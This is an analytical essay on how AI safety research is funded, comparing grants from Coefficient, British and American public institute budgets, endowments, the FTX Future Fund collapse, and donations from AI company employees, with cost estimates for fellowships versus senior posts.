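A dominant funder can act fast. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This saves applicants months of waiting, but it also means a few grantmakers can decide which careers exist. A researcher they turn down has few other places to ask for a large sum.

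### What an employer can promise

For years, MATS raised money for one or two cohorts at a time. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort and $1,240,840 for the fourth. Its 2024 award (*MATS Research*, 2024) covered two programmes. At one point MATS had a grant that paid its running costs for 12 months but did not cover another cohort, so its staff had jobs but did not know whether they would have fellows to train.

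An employer with only a year's money can't honestly offer a researcher a three-year job, only a one-year contract that it hopes to renew. Grants under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance typically last one or two years and pay $200,000 to $2 million a year.

Coefficient's largest recent grants offer somewhat more security. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Both grants are shorter than the four-year vesting schedule that keeps many Anthropic employees in their jobs.

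#### The British budget

Public budgets can run for longer. In the official plan, DSIT (2025), then AISI's parent department, gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26. AISI was then due to get £60 million a year for four years, until 2029–30. Mint reports an annual budget of about £66 million and £240 million from the government in 2025, but the first figure covers only 2025–26, and the second is the total of the four later budgets, not extra money.

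DSIT intended the money to maintain AISI's current operations. If inflation averaged 2%, the £60 million for 2029–30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, a sixth less than AISI had in 2025–26. That would make it hard to raise salaries without cutting posts.

The outlook improved when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) also lists this funding among the Budget's measures. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money must cover. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. If AISI had to spend it all at once, it could buy computing power but could not safely hire permanent staff.

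In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), the research advocacy group CaSE welcomed the longer planning period because it gives organisations more security and lets them plan. But DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from programmes that underspend, so an institute that struggles to fill its posts could lose the money for them.

#### The American budget

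The $10 million figure for CAISI, the US institute, is correct, but it is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the congressional statement for the 2026 financial year, which allots CAISI "up to" $10 million from at least $55 million for AI work at its parent agency. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress cited the same sum when asking for full funding in 2027.

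AISI's planned budget of £60 million is thus about eight times CAISI's, although Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The *Transformer* article also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needed more resources to recruit talented people for tours of duty. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, but Obernolte thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

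The political risk would remain even with a bigger budget. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason.

#### Endowments

An endowment is safer than a grant or a budget because an employer can spend the investment returns without asking anyone for more money, but it is expensive to set up. At a return of 4% a year, AISI would need an endowment of about £4.2 million to pay for one Level 7 researcher indefinitely, including pension. MATS would need more than $500 million to replace the donations it received in 2025 with investment returns each year.

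Funders who expect AI to change the world within a few years have a good reason not to wait for an endowment's returns. In its first five years, an endowment that paid out 4% a year would spend only a fifth of what the donor could have spent directly. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. These are reasons to prefer large multi-year grants to an endowment, but not to make a successful organisation reapply every year.

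### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion. The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. In November FTX ran out of money. The fund's staff resigned, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

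Some recipients had made plans or hired people because they expected money that never came. Others had already spent their grants when they learned that FTX's creditors might try to recover the money. Effective Ventures, the charity group to which 80,000 Hours then belonged, later agreed to pay about $27 million to the bankrupt company's estate. A researcher who had left a secure job for an FTX grant could lose the rest of her income and worry about having to repay what she had already spent.

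Open Philanthropy could still support some programmes, and it gave $1,538,000 for MATS's third cohort in the same month as the bankruptcy. Nobody could replace Coefficient's funding in this way today, because all the other funders in the bulletin together expect to give less in 2026 than Coefficient does.

Fraud on FTX's scale is rare, and nothing suggests it at Coefficient. An honest donor can still lose money, die or decide that another cause matters more. Nonprofits can protect their staff by keeping six months' or a year's costs in reserve, and funders can help by paying for several years in advance. If a funder pays a three-year grant in yearly instalments, the later payments depend on the funder still being able and willing to make them.

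### Money from company employees

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 created a new group of potential donors. Its option holders had about $73 billion in vested paper gains at the end of September. If they gave away 1% of that, for example, they would provide $730 million, nearly three-quarters of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Limits on selling shares will delay some gifts until at least 2027, and Coefficient says it is unclear how much money will come or when. It is expanding the organisations it supports now, partly so that they will be ready to use the money.

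These donations would depend heavily on the price of AI shares. A crash would leave employees with less to give and might cut the OpenAI Foundation's grants. It would also narrow the pay gap, so public-interest employers could find it easier to hire people but would have less money for salaries.

#### Too few places to give

Before the listing, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in *The Flood* that this wealth could flow into too few organisations. He was writing about political advocacy in Washington, where only a handful of groups have the experience to use large donations. Donors might provoke a backlash by giving these groups more than they could use well, or they might find nothing they liked and keep their money.

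Leicht's main example is a draft bill from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan. It would have strengthened and funded CAISI and set federal rules for advanced AI, but also overridden many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht worries that politicians who care about safety but disagree with these groups will now keep quiet. He admits that he liked the draft. He complains that donors have few alternatives to fund, but he doesn't blame any single group for choosing a strategy.

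Fellowships are less likely to provoke voters, so only part of the warning applies to them. But a software engineer who wants to pay for more safety researchers will probably have heard of MATS and few other programmes. If hundreds of such donors give to MATS, the field will get many more people chosen by one admissions process. Donors can avoid this by giving through Longview or through Manifund, which lets several people make grants independently.

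#### Can the recipients stay independent?

Suppose Anthropic employees provided half the budget of a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models. A bad test result could reduce the value of the donors' remaining shares. The nonprofit's managers would know this when they wrote their report, and it could influence them even if the donors asked for nothing. The donors might also prefer to fund people who think companies like Anthropic should build advanced AI, which could make it harder for critics of that view to get jobs.

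Defenders of these donations can reply that the existing money has conflicts too. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, though he has promised any return to philanthropy. Hundreds of separate donors would also have less power over a nonprofit than one donor who supplies almost all its money. And an employee who has sold all her shares no longer loses money when her company gets a bad result.

This reply is convincing for a general fellowship but less so for an organisation that judges a donor's employer. Such an organisation could refuse gifts from people who still own shares in the companies it tests, or take the money through a fund whose managers, rather than its donors, choose the grants. It could also publish its donors' names, as MATS does, and say which work for AI companies.

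Public bodies can also become dependent on companies. The British government is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The conflict of interest is milder than it would be at AISI, because the laboratory's main job is not to judge those companies, but losing their support would still be expensive.

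### What does an additional year cost?

A funder interested in public-interest retention needs to know the price of each year of work that would not have happened otherwise. The formula is:

**Cost per additional year = programme cost ÷ (fellows × rise in public-interest retention × years stayed)**

In an appeal for money to expand in 2026, Kidd said that each additional MATS fellow cost $40,800, up from about $24,400 in 2024. At that price, a cohort of 120 costs about $4.9 million. No study has measured how much MATS raises public-interest retention, so the table's rises of 5, 10 and 20 percentage points are assumptions. The three-year stay for each additional person is also an assumption.

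| Assumed rise | Additional people | Additional years | Cost per year at $40,800 a fellow | Cost per year at $104,000 a fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 18 | $272,000 | $693,000 |
| 10 points | 12 | 36 | $136,000 | $347,000 |
| 20 points | 24 | 72 | $68,000 | $173,000 |

Adding one person to a programme that already has offices and staff costs $40,800. The figure in the last column is MATS's 2025 donations divided by the roughly 200 fellows it was supporting each year. This crude average may be too high, because some of the money was probably for later programmes or extensions. The lower figure is more relevant to a small donor adding places, while anyone who had to replace Coefficient's funding would face a cost closer to the higher one.

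The lower price is already slightly out of date because the stipend for winter 2027 is $4,200 higher per fellow than in summer 2026. This raises the middle estimate from $136,000 to $150,000.

The assumed rise matters far more than such details. If MATS mostly admits people who would have found public-interest jobs anyway, the true rise could be close to zero and the cost per additional year would be enormous. The calculation also leaves out the research fellows do during the programme and any safety work they later do at companies. A funder who values those will think MATS is better value than the table shows.

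### More fellows, higher pay or senior posts?

Someone has to pay to employ the former fellow, as well as to run the programme. A Level 4 researcher costs AISI about £104,000 ($138,000) a year, including pension contributions. On the middle assumption and at the lower price, each additional year of work by a former fellow therefore costs about $274,000 in training and pay.

A Level 7 researcher costs AISI about $222,000 a year, including pension. If a new senior post goes to someone who would otherwise work for a company, it adds a year of senior public-interest work for less than the fellowship route costs per additional junior year. To match that cost, the fellowship would have to raise public-interest retention by about 16 percentage points. But if half the people hired for senior posts came from other public-interest employers, each additional senior year would cost $444,000.

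The need for supervision strengthens the case for senior posts. Suppose an institute has money for four junior researchers but won't hire them until it finds someone to supervise them. Hiring one senior researcher then allows five people to work, at a total cost of about $775,000 a year, or $155,000 per person. With so many fellows looking for jobs, the institute should have little trouble filling the junior posts.

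Raising everyone's pay is a more expensive way to keep people. A rise of $50,000 for each of 100 staff costs $5 million a year, about as much as the MATS cohort costs. If the rise persuades ten people who would have left to stay for a year, each additional year costs $500,000 on top of their normal pay, because the other 90 get the rise too. Paying more only to people the employer would struggle to replace would be cheaper, though colleagues who missed out might resent it.

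Coefficient is encouraging the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries. It has also approved $160 million for Irving's new organisation, Resolution, which is twice AISI's planned annual budget. Public-interest work will gain little if Resolution uses the money to hire from AISI, but hiring from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could bring in people whom the government could never have afforded.

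Funders can also pay people to create jobs. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations. It thinks many staff at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If those projects need experienced people, they could be short of staff even though two to four fellows may be competing for each new job.

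For now, funding senior posts and founders probably adds more public-interest work than spending the same amount on more fellows. Candidates for those posts will want to know how long the money will last. A funder could guarantee a Level 7 salary and pension for five years by setting aside about $1.1 million at the start, which is less than a quarter of the cost of adding 120 fellows.
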